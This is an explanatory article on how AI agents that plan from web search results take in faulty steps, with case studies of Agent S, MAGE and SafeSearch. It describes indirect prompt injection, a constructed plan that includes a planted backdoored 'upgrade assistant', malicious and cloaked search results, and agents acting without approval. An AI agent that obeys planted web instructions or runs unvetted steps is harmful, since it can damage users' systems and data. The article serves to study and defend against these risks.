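# Building agent plans from web search results: how errors and unvetted steps get in

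## What it means to plan from web search results

Some AI agents work out how to do a task by looking it up on the web. For example, a user might ask an agent to set up automatic backups in an accounting program. The agent sends a query to a search engine, a language model summarizes the top results, and the agent turns the summary into a list of steps. It then carries out the steps, often on a real computer with the user's accounts open. This sequence, from query to execution, is the planning pipeline. Mistakes can get in at any stage, and so can steps that someone deliberately put on a web page.

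A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it only produces text. It becomes an agent when a programmer puts it inside another program, called a scaffold, that turns some of its text into actions, such as searches, commands or clicks. The scaffold controls when the model searches, what it reads and what it may do, so two agents with the same model can behave quite differently if their scaffolds differ.

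For agents that work in a web browser, Ning, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of WebAgents*, write the basic loop as a formula:

*a*ₜ = *f*(*T*, *s*ₜ, {*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁})

*T* is the user's instruction, *s*ₜ is what the agent observes at step *t* (the text of a page or a screenshot), the curly brackets hold the actions so far, and *f* is the model, which produces the next action *a*ₜ. The action changes the page, the agent observes the new state, and the loop repeats until the task is done. The model receives both *T*, which the user wrote, and *s*ₜ, which a stranger may well have written, but the formula has no term for how much to trust either.

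Some agents go straight from the instruction to the next action. Others first split the task into sub-tasks, which Ning and colleagues call explicit planning. The planning pipeline uses this approach. The part of the agent that writes the task list is the planner, and the part that carries it out is the executor, though a single model may do both in turn.

### Why an agent looks up a procedure

A model's training text stops at a date called its knowledge cutoff. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that meet unreliable search results, lists the cutoffs and release dates of the models tested. For the nine proprietary models, all from 2025, the gap between cutoff and release ranged from five months (Google's Gemini 2.5 models) to fifteen (OpenAI's GPT-5-mini). People keep using a model long after its release, so its training text becomes more out of date. It contains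 only the old menu if the makers of the accounting program moved the backup setting after the cutoff, and nothing about the program if it came out after that date.

Rare tasks cause a different problem. A model may have learned very little about a procedure in an obscure program if only a handful of pages ever described it, even if the manual is years older than the cutoff. The model can still write a plausible list of steps based on similar programs, and that list looks the same as a correct one until somebody tries it. A search gives the model text about the program itself. Ning and colleagues count web search among the sources of outside knowledge that help an agent choose better actions, and Agent S, a system that operates a desktop computer, searches the web before it writes its sub-tasks.

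There are good reasons for an agent to search, but it searches mostly where the model lacks information, which also leaves the model poorly equipped to detect errors in the pages it finds. For example, a model that needed to look up the backup instructions would probably not recognise that they were outdated.

### Answering, reporting and acting

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching outside text and adding it to a model's input before the model writes. The model might then answer a question, write a long report, or decide what to do next, and the consequences of an error differ greatly among these uses.

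A bad web page can make an agent give a wrong answer, and the harm is a little worse when the agent uses the page in a report. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that read many web pages and write reports with citations, describes the main harm from these agents as a misleading report that the reader takes for a research conclusion. One corrupted claim may appear among dozens of correct citations, where a reader will have trouble spotting it. For agents that operate websites, the survey describes the main harm as an unsafe action.

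A person who reads an answer or a report may doubt it, check it, or never act on it. An agent working from a plan doesn't pause for this, so once a wrong step is on the task list, the agent may carry it out next. Correcting the text afterwards will not restore a deleted file or reverse a payment.

Dong and colleagues describe a case that falls just short of this. A developer used code from ChatGPT, which had taken it from an unreliable search result on the code-sharing site GitHub. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500. The account comes from a Twitter thread, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it happens. The developer had a chance to check the code before using it. If an agent adds the same code to its own task list and runs it, nobody gets that chance unless the scaffold pauses for approval. This is an unvetted step, meaning one that came from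 the web and that neither a person nor a reliable check examined before it ran.

Luo and colleagues observe that research agents mostly just read the web, but that recent products combine this research with sending emails, filling in forms and writing code. In such a product, a single summary may serve as both the user's report and the agent's instructions.

### A curated collection and the open web

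Much of what researchers know about RAG comes from systems that search a fixed collection, such as a company's manuals. Dong and colleagues use the term RAG only for these systems, but in the broader sense given above, an agent that searches the web is also doing RAG. The two kinds of system differ in who controls the text they search.

With a curated collection, the developer chooses the documents. They can still be wrong, since even a company's own manual goes out of date, but the developer can audit them before anyone asks a question and delete any bad ones. An attacker who wants to corrupt the answers first has to get text into the collection, which is fairly hard.

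On the open web that requirement nearly disappears. Anyone can publish a page, and on many popular pages anyone can add a comment or edit the text. A search company ranks the results by an undisclosed method, and the ranking can change from day to day. The agent's developer controls neither the pages nor their order, and cannot delete a bad page. The developer can only make the agent handle whatever results it receives while it is running. For this reason, Dong and colleagues doubt that protections from RAG research will readily carry over to search agents. Their doubt seems fair, at least for protections that work by cleaning the collection.

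The amount of reading also matters. Luo and colleagues compare a classic RAG system, which retrieves once per question, with a deep research agent, which may retrieve tens or hundreds of times. The agent bases each new query partly on what it has already read, so one page can influence which pages it sees later. An agent that only needs to find where a backup setting has gone will search far less, but it too may find a term on one page and then search for it.

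### From WebGPT to the task-list agents

Language models could search the web before they could do much else on it. Luo and colleagues begin their history with WebGPT, OpenAI's 2021 question-answering system, as the point from which models could call a search engine and read pages while reasoning. Agents that set their own tasks and started on them came to wide attention in the spring of 2023 with two open-source projects that people still mention together, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI. The two projects differed considerably on web search.

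An early version of *Auto-GPT* (2023) had most of the pipeline for planning from web search results. Its feature list included web search, OpenAI's GPT-4 for writing text, and the weaker GPT-3.5 for summaries. To process a web page, the program split the text into pieces of at most 8,192 characters and asked a model the agent's question about each piece. It then ran the model again on the combined results. If a piece did not contain the answer, the model's instructions were to summarise the text anyway. GPT-4 could therefore choose its next action based on a weaker model's summary of summaries, and an irrelevant page could still produce a summary.

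Auto-GPT required the user to approve each action. A slightly later release let the user approve a series of commands at once, before seeing them. Auto-GPT also had a "continuous mode" that required no approval. The developers advised against using it, warning that it might "carry out actions you would not usually authorise".

BabyAGI contributed the explicit task list. Its author, Yohei Nakajima, described the loop in the notes to *babyagi* (2023). The program takes the first task on the list, has a model carry it out, and stores the result in a database. It then has the model write new tasks based on that result and reorders the whole list. The loop contains no web search. In an interview, Arize AI's *What Is BabyAGI?*, Nakajima said that his first prototype could search the web, but he wanted to release a bare framework, so he removed the tools and kept 105 lines of code. The first published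 BabyAGI therefore planned from what its model had learned in training and the results of earlier tasks.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, warned in its documentation page *BabyAGI* that without tools the program would write a task list but get no concrete results when it executed the tasks. The next example on the page added a search tool. Nakajima's later variant, BabyCatAGI, also combined a task list with web search again in one small program. According to the agent directory of the software company E2B, the variant's search tool found pages, copied their text, split it up and extracted the relevant parts, and the program combined the results into a summary report.

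Nakajima saw the danger in letting such a program act. In the same interview, he recommended keeping a person in the loop during testing and removing them only after reaching a certain level of confidence and setting up monitors to catch errors.

### Five faults

Suppose again that the accounting program's makers moved the backup setting last month and the user's agent has searched for instructions. A faulty step can get onto the task list in five ways.

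The agent may have found a *bad source*, a page that is wrong, out of date, or about another product with a similar name. A bad source alone can make the plan wrong, even if the model's summary is faithful, meaning that the source text supports it, whether or not that text is true. For example, a faithful summary of last year's instructions may direct the agent to a menu that has since changed.

A *distorted summary* is a model's inaccurate account of accurate pages. A search engine's snippet is a passage from a single page, but in a planning pipeline the model usually writes the summary in its own words from several pages. It can leave out the condition that a step applies only to the desktop edition, or combine two procedures into one that no page recommends.

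A *missing or unsuitable step* can occur even when the summary is accurate. The list may not tell the user to close the ledger first, perhaps because the page's author took it for granted. Or it may include a step that is generally correct but wrong for this user, who has no administrator rights.

An *invented step* is a step, command or name that no retrieved page supports. For example, if the pages don't give the name of a new menu, the model may use the name that such a menu usually has. Even if the guess is right, as it sometimes is, the step is still invented because no page supports it. Provenance, the record of which page each claim or step came from, helps identify invented steps because they have no source page.

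A *planted step* is one that somebody got into the agent's plan by writing web content for that purpose, to benefit themselves at the user's expense. The content may include instructions that the agent obeys as if they came from the user, which is called indirect prompt injection. It may also contain only ordinary-looking advice, which the agent uses as it would any other advice. Researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test runs in which the harmful outcome being tested for occurs.

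Of these, only the planted step requires an attacker. Summaries can lose conditions and models can invent menu names even when every page in the results is honest. A bad source may come from a blogger who never updated an old post or from someone who wants to mislead the reader. Advertising is harder to classify. Dong and colleagues class sponsored advertisements as a non-adversarial risk, along with misinformation and bias, and reserve "adversarial" for prompt injection and harmful outputs. But a seller who writes a page to make agents recommend an inferior product has a purpose the user does not share, so it is unclear why this should count as non-adversarial.

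Luo and colleagues include failures without an attacker as the lowest level of their threat model, reasoning that these failures cause the same harm as attacks and share defences with them. For the user with no backups, the harm is about the same either way. The distinction matters more for estimating risk, because the rate of accidental errors depends on the pages and the model, while an attacker can pick the task, try different wordings and keep the one that works.

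## How the pipeline turns a query into a task list

*Agent S* (Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses formulas to describe how the open-source desktop agent of the same name plans, so a reader can follow a piece of web text from the search to the task list. The agent's planner is called the Manager, and its executor is called the Worker.

### From a request to a queue of subtasks

The Manager starts with the user's task, *T*, and its first view of the screen, *O*. The view combines a screenshot with a machine-readable list of the buttons, menus and text on the screen. In slightly simplified symbols, the Manager then does four things:

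*Q* = LLM(*T*, *O*)

*W* = Retrieve(web, *Q*)

*E* = Retrieve(memory, *Q*)

*F* = LLM(*E*, *W*)

In the first call, a language model (LLM) writes a search query, *Q*, in the form "How to do X". The model's input includes the screen as well as the task, so if the user asks to remove an account while the mail program Thunderbird is open, the query can mention Thunderbird.

The Manager sends the query to Perplexica, an open-source search engine that uses a language model to write an answer from the pages it finds. The web knowledge the Manager receives, *W*, is therefore already a summary.

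The Manager also uses the query to search a memory of the agent's earlier tasks. This memory holds summaries of successful and failed attempts, without the individual clicks. A model labels each attempt a success or a failure, and no person checks the labels. The closest match is the past experience, *E*.

Another model call combines *E* and *W* into a single guideline, *F*. The Manager writes a queue of subtasks from *F*, ordered so that each subtask comes after those it depends on, and adds notes to each. The Worker takes the subtasks in turn. It looks up similar subtasks in a second memory, which does include the individual actions, and then chooses one action at a time until it reports that the subtask is done or has failed. If the subtask has failed, the Manager writes a new set of subtasks based on the current state of the screen.

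A sentence on a web page therefore goes through several model calls before it affects a click. Perplexica's model summarises it, the fusion step rewrites it, the Manager turns it into a subtask, and the Worker interprets the subtask. Each call can drop a condition or add a detail. The formulas also have no term for the source of the advice. *F* is one block of text that doesn't mark which advice came from the software's maker, a forum or the agent's own past attempts.

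The past experience also depends on the web. Before the tests, Agashe and colleagues filled the memories by having Agent S practise on made-up tasks, guided only by web knowledge. If the agent followed a wrong web step and the evaluating model mistook the result for a success, the step could be retrieved later as experience. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

### How much the search helped in 2024

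Agashe and colleagues tested how much each component contributed by removing it and running the agent again. They ran the agent with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 65 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real programs on the Ubuntu operating system.

| Version of Agent S | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 26.15% |
| Without web knowledge | 16.80% |
| Without summaries of past tasks | 21.41% |
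| Without detailed memory of subtasks | 18.46% |
| Without any of the three | 13.85% |

Removing web knowledge caused the largest drop, but it was only about six tasks. In office programs, web knowledge made no difference. These results are also outdated. A later system from the same company, Simular, completed 72.6% of OSWorld tasks by making ten attempts at each one and having a model choose the best. A model that knows more about common programs may need the web less.

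The researchers found planning errors, such as inaccurate information in the plan or subtasks that did not fit the task, in about 35% of the failed tasks. Clicking in the wrong place (53%) and poor decisions during execution (80%) were more common, and one failure could involve all three. These categories don't show whether a planning error came from a web page or from the model itself.

### Replanning, and then no Manager

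Agent S kept to its queue unless a subtask failed. *Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that rewrites the rest of the plan after every subgoal, even a successful one. The Manager bases the new plan on the user's instruction, the earlier subgoals and the latest view of the screen. On a sample of 65 OSWorld tasks, replanning after every subgoal raised the success rate by 4.62 percentage points (three tasks) when the agent could take 15 steps and by 6.15 points (four tasks) when it could take 50.

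Replanning should help most with mistakes that show on the screen. If the plan names a menu that no longer exists, the Manager can detect that it is missing and look for another route. A wrong step that works as written is harder to notice. If the plan includes deleting a folder that the user still needs, the screen will show that the folder is gone, which matches the plan.

Agent S2 kept Agent S's knowledge base, including the web knowledge. It was also better at clicking in the right place, and Agashe and colleagues found that planning failures were now the most common kind. These failures typically happened because the manager had inaccurate information about the subtasks or wrote a plan that did not match the task.

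The next version, Agent S3, dropped the Manager. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared the versions on 361 OSWorld tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5. Agent S2 completed 48.8% of the tasks, and the same agent without its hierarchy of manager and worker completed 57.9%. Agent S3, which can also write and run code, completed 62.6%. Removing the hierarchy also cut the average number of model calls per task from about 74 to 41. The researchers argue that newer models can keep a short plan in their context, so a separate planner is often unnecessary and can do harm when its subgoals go out of date.

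It is less clear whether Agent S3 still uses web search. In its formula, the next action depends on the user's instruction and the history of observations and actions. The formula has no term for web knowledge, but this does not rule out a search elsewhere in the program. Simular says in its setup guide that Agent S works best with web retrieval, but this is optional and users have to install Perplexica to get it. Two people running Agent S may therefore have agents that plan from different information.

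An agent without a Manager can still act on a bad web page. But it doesn't write a complete task list first, so a person who wants to check the plan can see less of it before the agent starts.

### Other ways to divide the work

MindSearch, a question-answering system from 2024, uses separate models for planning and searching. Its planner breaks a question into smaller ones and arranges them in a graph. Searcher models look up the smaller questions, and the planner extends the graph as their answers come back. Because the planner works from those answers, it has little chance of noticing when a searcher misreads a page. MindSearch plans what to look up and then writes an answer, so an error would probably lead to a misdirected search or a wrong answer.

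Mobile-Agent-v3, a 2025 system for phones and desktop computers, is closer to Agent S. It starts by retrieving outside knowledge, which its manager uses to split the instruction into subgoals. The manager revises these subgoals as the work goes on. A mistake in the retrieved knowledge can therefore shape the whole first plan, but the manager may correct the plan after later observations.

MAGE, described in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026), gets its procedures from the software's manual. It splits each manual into sections, then converts each section and the user's task into separate lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It picks the five sections whose numbers are most similar to the task's. A planning model reads these sections, the task and the first screenshot, and writes a numbered plan. A smaller model then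 carries out the task, with the plan in its input at every step.

Unlike in Agent S2, the plan never changes during the task, though the smaller model can still depart from it when the screen doesn't match. MAGE avoids much of the risk of the open web by using a curated manual, but the planning model can still misread what it retrieves.

### What a procedure from outside is worth

Both agents that Yoon and colleagues tested did better with MAGE. Across five programs in OSWorld, one agent's score rose from 36.8% to 47.3% and the other's from 47.5% to 53.7%. On 30 tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program that several widely used benchmarks leave out, the agents' scores rose by about 23 and 19 points.

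MAGE also trains the agents on practice tasks that a model generates from the manual, so the plans account for only part of these gains. To separate the two effects, the researchers tested one agent on 47 tasks in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc. It completed 14.5% of the tasks with neither plans nor training, 14.9% with training alone, 25.5% with plans alone, and 34.0% with both. Plans alone added 11 percentage points, or about five tasks. This result comes from a single run, and the agent's unaided score varied by several points between runs, so the true effect could be noticeably smaller or larger.

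It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the manual. The planner had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the agent only 7 billion, so the agent may have benefited from any plan the larger model wrote. In one Calc task, the agent without a plan repeated the same three clicks 16 times and ran out of steps. It finished in five steps with a plan based on the manual, and in seven with a plan the larger model wrote without the manual.

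Yoon and colleagues also gave the trained agent plans made from worse manuals. Replacing the 2021 manual with one from 2010 lowered the success rate from 34.0% to 25.5%, and keeping only a quarter of the 2021 manual lowered it to 17.0%. The agent succeeded 14.9% of the time without plans, so on these tasks even an old or incomplete manual was no worse than none.

When retrieval was poor, plans from five random sections oddly did better (27.7%) than plans from the sections ranked sixth to tenth (14.9%). A section on a similar but different feature may lead to worse plans than an irrelevant one, which the planner can ignore. But each figure comes from one run on 47 tasks, so the difference may also be chance.

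A planner can produce faulty plans even without a bad web page. In a manual check of 47 plans for Calc, only 34 (72%) followed a valid procedure, even though the reviewers forgave minor errors. The planner had the official manual and faced no attacker.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, came closer to testing the open web. They mainly studied whether agents benefit from predicting the results of their actions, but they also tested giving agents a tutorial for the task. For 110 of 360 OSWorld tasks, a person found a tutorial online and followed it to check that it worked. For the other 250, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the web and wrote a tutorial from the task and a screenshot. Nobody checked these before the agents used them, so they are very similar to the summaries in a planning pipeline.

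The table shows the success rates of three Qwen models with and without tutorials. The OSWorld figures use a 50-step limit. ScienceBoard is a set of 169 tasks in scientific software, and Gemini wrote all of its tutorials.

| Model and benchmark | Without a tutorial | With a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, OSWorld | 34.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, OSWorld | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, OSWorld | 65.7% | 68.2% |
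| Qwen3-VL-32B, ScienceBoard | 14.8% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ScienceBoard | 29.0% | 44.2% |

With a tutorial, the strongest model gained only 2.5 points on everyday tasks but 15 points in the scientific programs, which it probably knew less about. This fits the idea that agents should search when they know little about a task. But tutorials didn't help in TeXstudio, an editor for scientific documents, where both models scored 12.5% with or without one.

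On the 110 tasks that had both a Gemini tutorial and an online tutorial verified by people, Nguyen and colleagues found no significant difference in usefulness between the two. One of the researchers reviewed 20 pairs by hand, judged 18 of Gemini's tutorials correct and two partly correct, and preferred Gemini's version in 17 pairs. Gemini's tutorials named the actual objects on the screen, while the online ones explained a feature in general and sometimes left out a step the task needed.

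This is good evidence that a model can write useful instructions from web results for common software, but weaker evidence about pages that no one would find in a benchmark. In at least one of the 20 cases, Gemini had searched for the benchmark task's own files, so some tutorials may have drawn on material that an ordinary user's task would not have. The tests also had no attacker, and they scored whether the agent completed the task, so an agent that completed it but damaged something else could still count as successful.

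Some tutorials failed because they left out one step. In the astronomy program Celestia, the task was to travel to Neptune. Gemini's tutorial gave the steps as selecting Neptune in a list and then pressing G, right-clicking or double-clicking, as if the three were equivalent. But G works in the main view only after a click there, which the tutorial left out. Without that click, pressing G only made the list jump to another entry, Gonggong, while the view stayed on Earth. The agent tried G first and used up its five steps before it reached the option that worked.

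### A constructed example: upgrading a database

No agent produced the plan below. It is a constructed example that puts all five faults into one task list.

A user asks an agent to upgrade PostgreSQL, a database, from version 16 to version 18 on a Linux server. These major versions may store data on disk in different formats, so the new server cannot directly open the old files. PostgreSQL includes a program, pg_upgrade, to move the databases across.

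The official PostgreSQL documentation gives roughly this procedure for an ordinary single server. The user installs the new version next to the old one, along with new versions of any extensions, and creates an empty data directory with compatible settings. The user then stops both servers and runs the new version's pg_upgrade, which has a check mode for finding problems beforehand. Next, the user restores the access settings, starts the new server and updates the statistics that help the database run queries quickly. The user deletes the old data only when satisfied with the upgrade. Until then, the user can go back to version 16, because pg_upgrade by default copies the data and leaves the old files alone.

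The agent's query is "How to upgrade PostgreSQL 16 to 18 on Linux". It gets five results:

1. The official documentation for pg_upgrade.
2. A hosting company's guide, which is correct for servers with that company's standard settings.
3. A 2019 blog post about upgrading from version 11 to version 12, which was correct at the time.
4. A forum answer about freeing disk space, which recommends keeping the old data until the new server has run without problems for a week.
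5. A page that promotes a free "upgrade assistant". Its author wrote the page to get software with a hidden back door onto other people's servers.

A model summarises the results as follows:

> Install PostgreSQL 18 next to version 16. An upgrade assistant can check for problems in advance. Create a new data directory with the same settings as the old one. Stop both servers and run pg_upgrade from version 18. Start the new server and run analyze_new_cluster.sh to rebuild the statistics. Then delete the old data directory to free disk space.

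The planner turns this summary into eight steps:

| Step | Fault | Where it entered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Install PostgreSQL 18 next to version 16 | None | |
| 2. Download and run the upgrade assistant | Planted step | Search results |
| 3. Create a new data directory with the default settings | Unsuitable step | Task list |
| 4. Stop both servers | None | |
| 5. Run version 18's pg_upgrade | None | |
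| 6. Start the new server and run analyze_new_cluster.sh | Bad source | Search results |
| 7. Run pg_upgrade with the option --verify-data to confirm that all the data arrived | Invented step | Task list |
| 8. Delete the old data directory | Distorted summary | Summary |

The planted assistant ended up in step 2 because the summary included the page's advice like any other advice. The step doesn't look unusual, since step 1 also installs software.

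Step 3 would work for many users but not this one. Data checksums, which detect damaged data, are on by default in version 18 but were off by default in version 16, and this user never changed the setting. pg_upgrade won't run if the old and new settings differ. The summary correctly included the requirement that they match, but the planner wrote "default" without checking the old settings.

The script in step 6 comes from the 2019 blog post, which the summary reports accurately but which is out of date. Older versions of pg_upgrade created the script, but since version 14 the program has only printed the command for the user to run.

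No search result mentions the option in step 7, and pg_upgrade has no such option. The planner made it up, perhaps because the real check mode has a similar purpose.

The deletion in step 8 is a real part of the procedure, but the summary left out when to do it. The official documentation says to do it once the user is satisfied, and the forum answer says to wait a week.

Three of these faults would cause errors. pg_upgrade would stop at step 5 because of the checksums, the script in step 6 would not exist, and the program would reject the unknown option in step 7. An agent that reads error messages carefully might fix all three. The assistant in step 2 and the deletion in step 8 would run without an error. If the agent responded to the error in step 7 by skipping the check, it would delete the old data before anyone had verified the new server. The user could not then return to version 16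 without a separate backup.

Listing a source for each step in the task list would help with some of these problems. Step 7 would have no source, step 2 would have only the promotional page, and step 6 would have a post from 2019. But step 8 would have two good sources, including the official documentation, so somebody would have to open one of the pages and read the rest of the sentence to find the fault.

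## Poor queries and low-quality sources

In the PostgreSQL example, the agent's query included both version numbers, which gave the agent a fair chance of finding current pages. The query left out data checksums, the setting that would stop the upgrade, because the agent hadn't yet looked at the server's settings.

A search engine receives only the query, so any detail of the user's task that the model leaves out can't influence which pages come back. In the formulas for Agent S, for example, the web knowledge *W* depends on the query *Q* and not directly on the task *T*. The planner may still have the missing detail, but it has to apply it to pages found with a less specific query.

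### Vague, drifting and one-sided queries

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined the full logs of search agents to find where they went wrong. For questions with short factual answers, they drew about 100 from each of four benchmarks and ran two models on them, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the openly available MiroThinker-30B. Both models used the same scaffold, with only a search tool and a tool for opening pages. GPT-5 then labelled the errors in the logs.

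Some query errors are mechanical. An agent may send the search engine its own internal notes or a string of stray symbols that matches no page. Each of these errors occurred in 1% to 2% of MiroThinker's 19,574 steps. More often, in 13% of steps, the agent used a tool for the wrong job, for example by searching for a web address instead of opening the page.

Agents often recover from mechanical errors, since an error message or an empty result shows that something went wrong. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, 72% of MiroThinker's steps contained a mechanical error (counting failed attempts to open pages), but the model still answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, which requires long searches across many sites, only 25% of its steps contained a mechanical error, and it answered 17% of the questions correctly.

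A vague query can do more damage because it returns readable pages. Yu and colleagues label a search an "ineffective query" if it is too broad or fits the task poorly. Agents often repeated such searches almost unchanged after getting nothing useful. The table shows how many of the about 100 runs for each model and benchmark got this label.

| Benchmark | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
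| BrowseComp | 47 | 41 |
| BrowseComp-zh (in Chinese) | 25 | 20 |
| GAIA | 3 | 3 |
| XBench-DS | 4 | 3 |

The benchmark mattered much more than the model. Instructions for a popular database are easier to find than most BrowseComp answers, so an agent may write few bad queries for common tasks. But agents need the web most for obscure programs, where the right page is also hard to find.

GPT-5's labels may not be fully reliable. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the share of runs without an error was within five percentage points of the share of correct answers. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that their categories describe real causes of failure. The close match could also mean that GPT-5 checked runs more closely for errors when the answer was wrong.

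In longer tasks, an agent can lose track of the user's requirements and give more weight to side details as retrieved text fills its input. GPT-5 flagged this "goal drifting" in 51 of 100 reports from a system called Open Deep Research and in 7 of 100 from Step Deep Research, though Step Deep Research's reports more often contained unsupported claims. The two systems used different models, so it is unclear whether the scaffold or the model caused the difference. The definition of drift covered only the content of the reports, but drift probably affects an agent's later queries too.

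Agents may also make up for poor queries by searching more. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compares agents with human searchers on questions about a collection of 800 PDF documents. The best agents were as accurate as the people but got largely different questions right. They compensated for weak planning with large numbers of searches and kept getting stuck in unproductive loops. These extra searches mostly waste time and money in a fixed collection, but on the open web each one can also bring in more unchecked pages.

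A precise, relevant query can still return one-sided results. Suppose a user wants to move a company's books to a new accounting program, and the agent searches for successful migrations. Every page it finds may be accurate, but the results will leave out companies whose migrations failed and the precautions they wish they had taken. A faithful summary of these pages would be too optimistic, and the planner would have little reason to add a step for returning to the old program.

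It is hard to say how often agents write such queries, because Yu and colleagues have no category for them. The closest one is for agents that overlook conflicting sources or rely too heavily on one of them. GPT-5 found this in 10 of the Open Deep Research reports and 23 of the Step Deep Research reports, but an agent can make either mistake after a balanced query.

### How often a search returns a poor page

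Even a good query can return bad pages. For the SafeSearch study, Dong and colleagues estimated how often this happens in ordinary searches. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write a plausible query for each of 1,000 fictional user profiles, then collected up to ten Google results per query. GPT-4.1 also judged whether each of the 8,933 results came from a content farm, a site that publishes shallow articles stuffed with search terms to rank highly. It flagged 380, or 4.3%.

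This figure is rough because no real user typed the queries and a model did the judging. The share of results with errors could also be higher or lower than 4.3%, because a shallow page full of advertisements can still give correct instructions, and an outdated manual can give wrong ones even though it isn't a content farm.

An agent usually reads several results, which raises its chance of getting at least one poor page. If each result has a probability *p* of being poor, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* results is poor is:

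1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.043 and five results, this gives 1 − 0.957⁵, or about 20%.

| Results read | Chance of at least one content-farm page |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 50 | 89% |

Results from one search are probably not independent, though. Content farms write about popular search topics, so their pages are likely to cluster in the results for certain queries. As an extreme case, suppose that all the content-farm results belonged to a tenth of the queries. For those queries, 43% of the results would be poor, and five results would include a poor page 94% of the time. The other queries would never return one, so the average chance across all queries would be about 9%. The 20% figure is therefore closer to an upper estimate, and the risk for a particular task depends heavily on its subject.

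Figures in Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* allow a rough check of the formula. Netcraft, a security company, asked AI search assistants how to reach various brands' online services, and 0.28% of the 20,706 links in their answers were malicious. With about seven links per answer, the formula predicts that 2.0% of answers would contain a malicious link. The actual figure was 1.7%, which suggests that malicious links tended only slightly to appear in the same answers. These malicious pages are much rarer than content farms, but each is more dangerous because an attacker controlled it.

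*Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a larger test of malicious results, the WebSec Benchmark, which AIR Research Lab published in November 2026. The lab sent 4,719 programming queries to eight search services that agents use, including Brave, Exa, Perplexity and Tavily, and checked more than 282,000 results. The queries were about ordinary work, such as fixing errors, installing packages and choosing software libraries.

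All eight services returned content already known to be malicious, at rates ranging from 0.8% to 2.2% of searches. This happened in 534 searches in total, or about 1.4% of the 37,752 searches there would have been if every service received every query. AIR also reports 1,026 exposures, but that total includes content it considers risky as well as content known to be malicious.

A coding agent may run many searches for one task. At 1.4% per search, an agent that ran 20 independent searches would have a 25% chance of getting at least one known-malicious result. The real chance is probably lower because searches for the same task tend to return similar pages.

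AIR found some malicious pages on abandoned domains that somebody had registered again and filled with new content. These domains still ranked well in search results, so a site's old reputation is weak evidence that its current instructions are safe. Other pages imitated the documentation of real software packages under slightly misspelt names, and some contained prompt injections. AIR fetched every page twice, once as an agent and once as an ordinary browser, because some sites show agents different text from what people see.

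The WebSec figures warrant caution. The lab belongs to AIR Security, a company with a commercial interest in security problems. AIR has not released its queries or its scanner, so outsiders can't yet check the results. It also wrote the queries itself, although Faisal calls them real. It started with 8,684 recorded sessions of coding agents, picked the 850 with the most searching, and wrote 50 plausible searches for each. Agents that search so much may be working on unusual problems.

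The benchmark also counts what the search services returned, not what an agent did with it. An agent might ignore a malicious page or install the software it recommends.

### What one bad page does to an answer

A poor page does no harm if the model ignores it. Dong and colleagues tested whether search results change a model's advice, using 1,000 yes-or-no health questions written by GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, answered each question with and without Google results. Its answer changed on 46 questions. Most of these changes were toward accepting a risky treatment, often because the search had returned anecdotes from blogs. A small model can change its answer between runs even without new information, so the search results may not explain all 46 changes.

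The main part of SafeSearch is a controlled test with 300 cases. Each case has an innocent query, a specific bad outcome, an unreliable web page that could cause it, and a checklist for judging the agent's answer. OpenAI's o4-mini designed the cases, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the pages and judged the answers. Human reviewers agreed with its judgements more than 95% of the time. There are 60 cases for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful output, prompt injection and misinformation.

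The agent's first search returns the top five Google results, with the unreliable page added at the end. Any later searches return only real results. The unreliable page always describes an event after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model can't check it against what it learned in training.

The researchers ran 17 models in two scaffolds. In the *search workflow*, a program sends the user's exact words to Google, and the model writes an answer from the results. With *tool calling*, the model writes its own queries and decides whether to search again. They also ran five of the models in a *deep research* scaffold, which splits the question into smaller ones, searches for each, and checks whether it needs more information before writing the answer. The table shows the ASR for three models tested in all three scaffolds.

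| Model | Search workflow | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |

Newer models did much better. GPT-5 had an ASR of 18.4% in the search workflow and 5.0% with tool calling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ASR, 4.6%, with tool calling, but 19.8% in the search workflow. Both models were considerably more vulnerable in the search workflow, where the program didn't let them check other sources.

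The scaffold also affects the quality of ordinary work. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their business. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. A test of a model in one scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

SafeSearch probably makes long searches look somewhat safer than they are. The unreliable page appears only in the first search, so each later search gives the agent more real pages to compare it with. On the open web, later searches can also return more bad pages. When Dong and colleagues made the agent search three times, the attack success rate was higher if the unreliable page appeared in the third search, when the agent had no more chances to check it.

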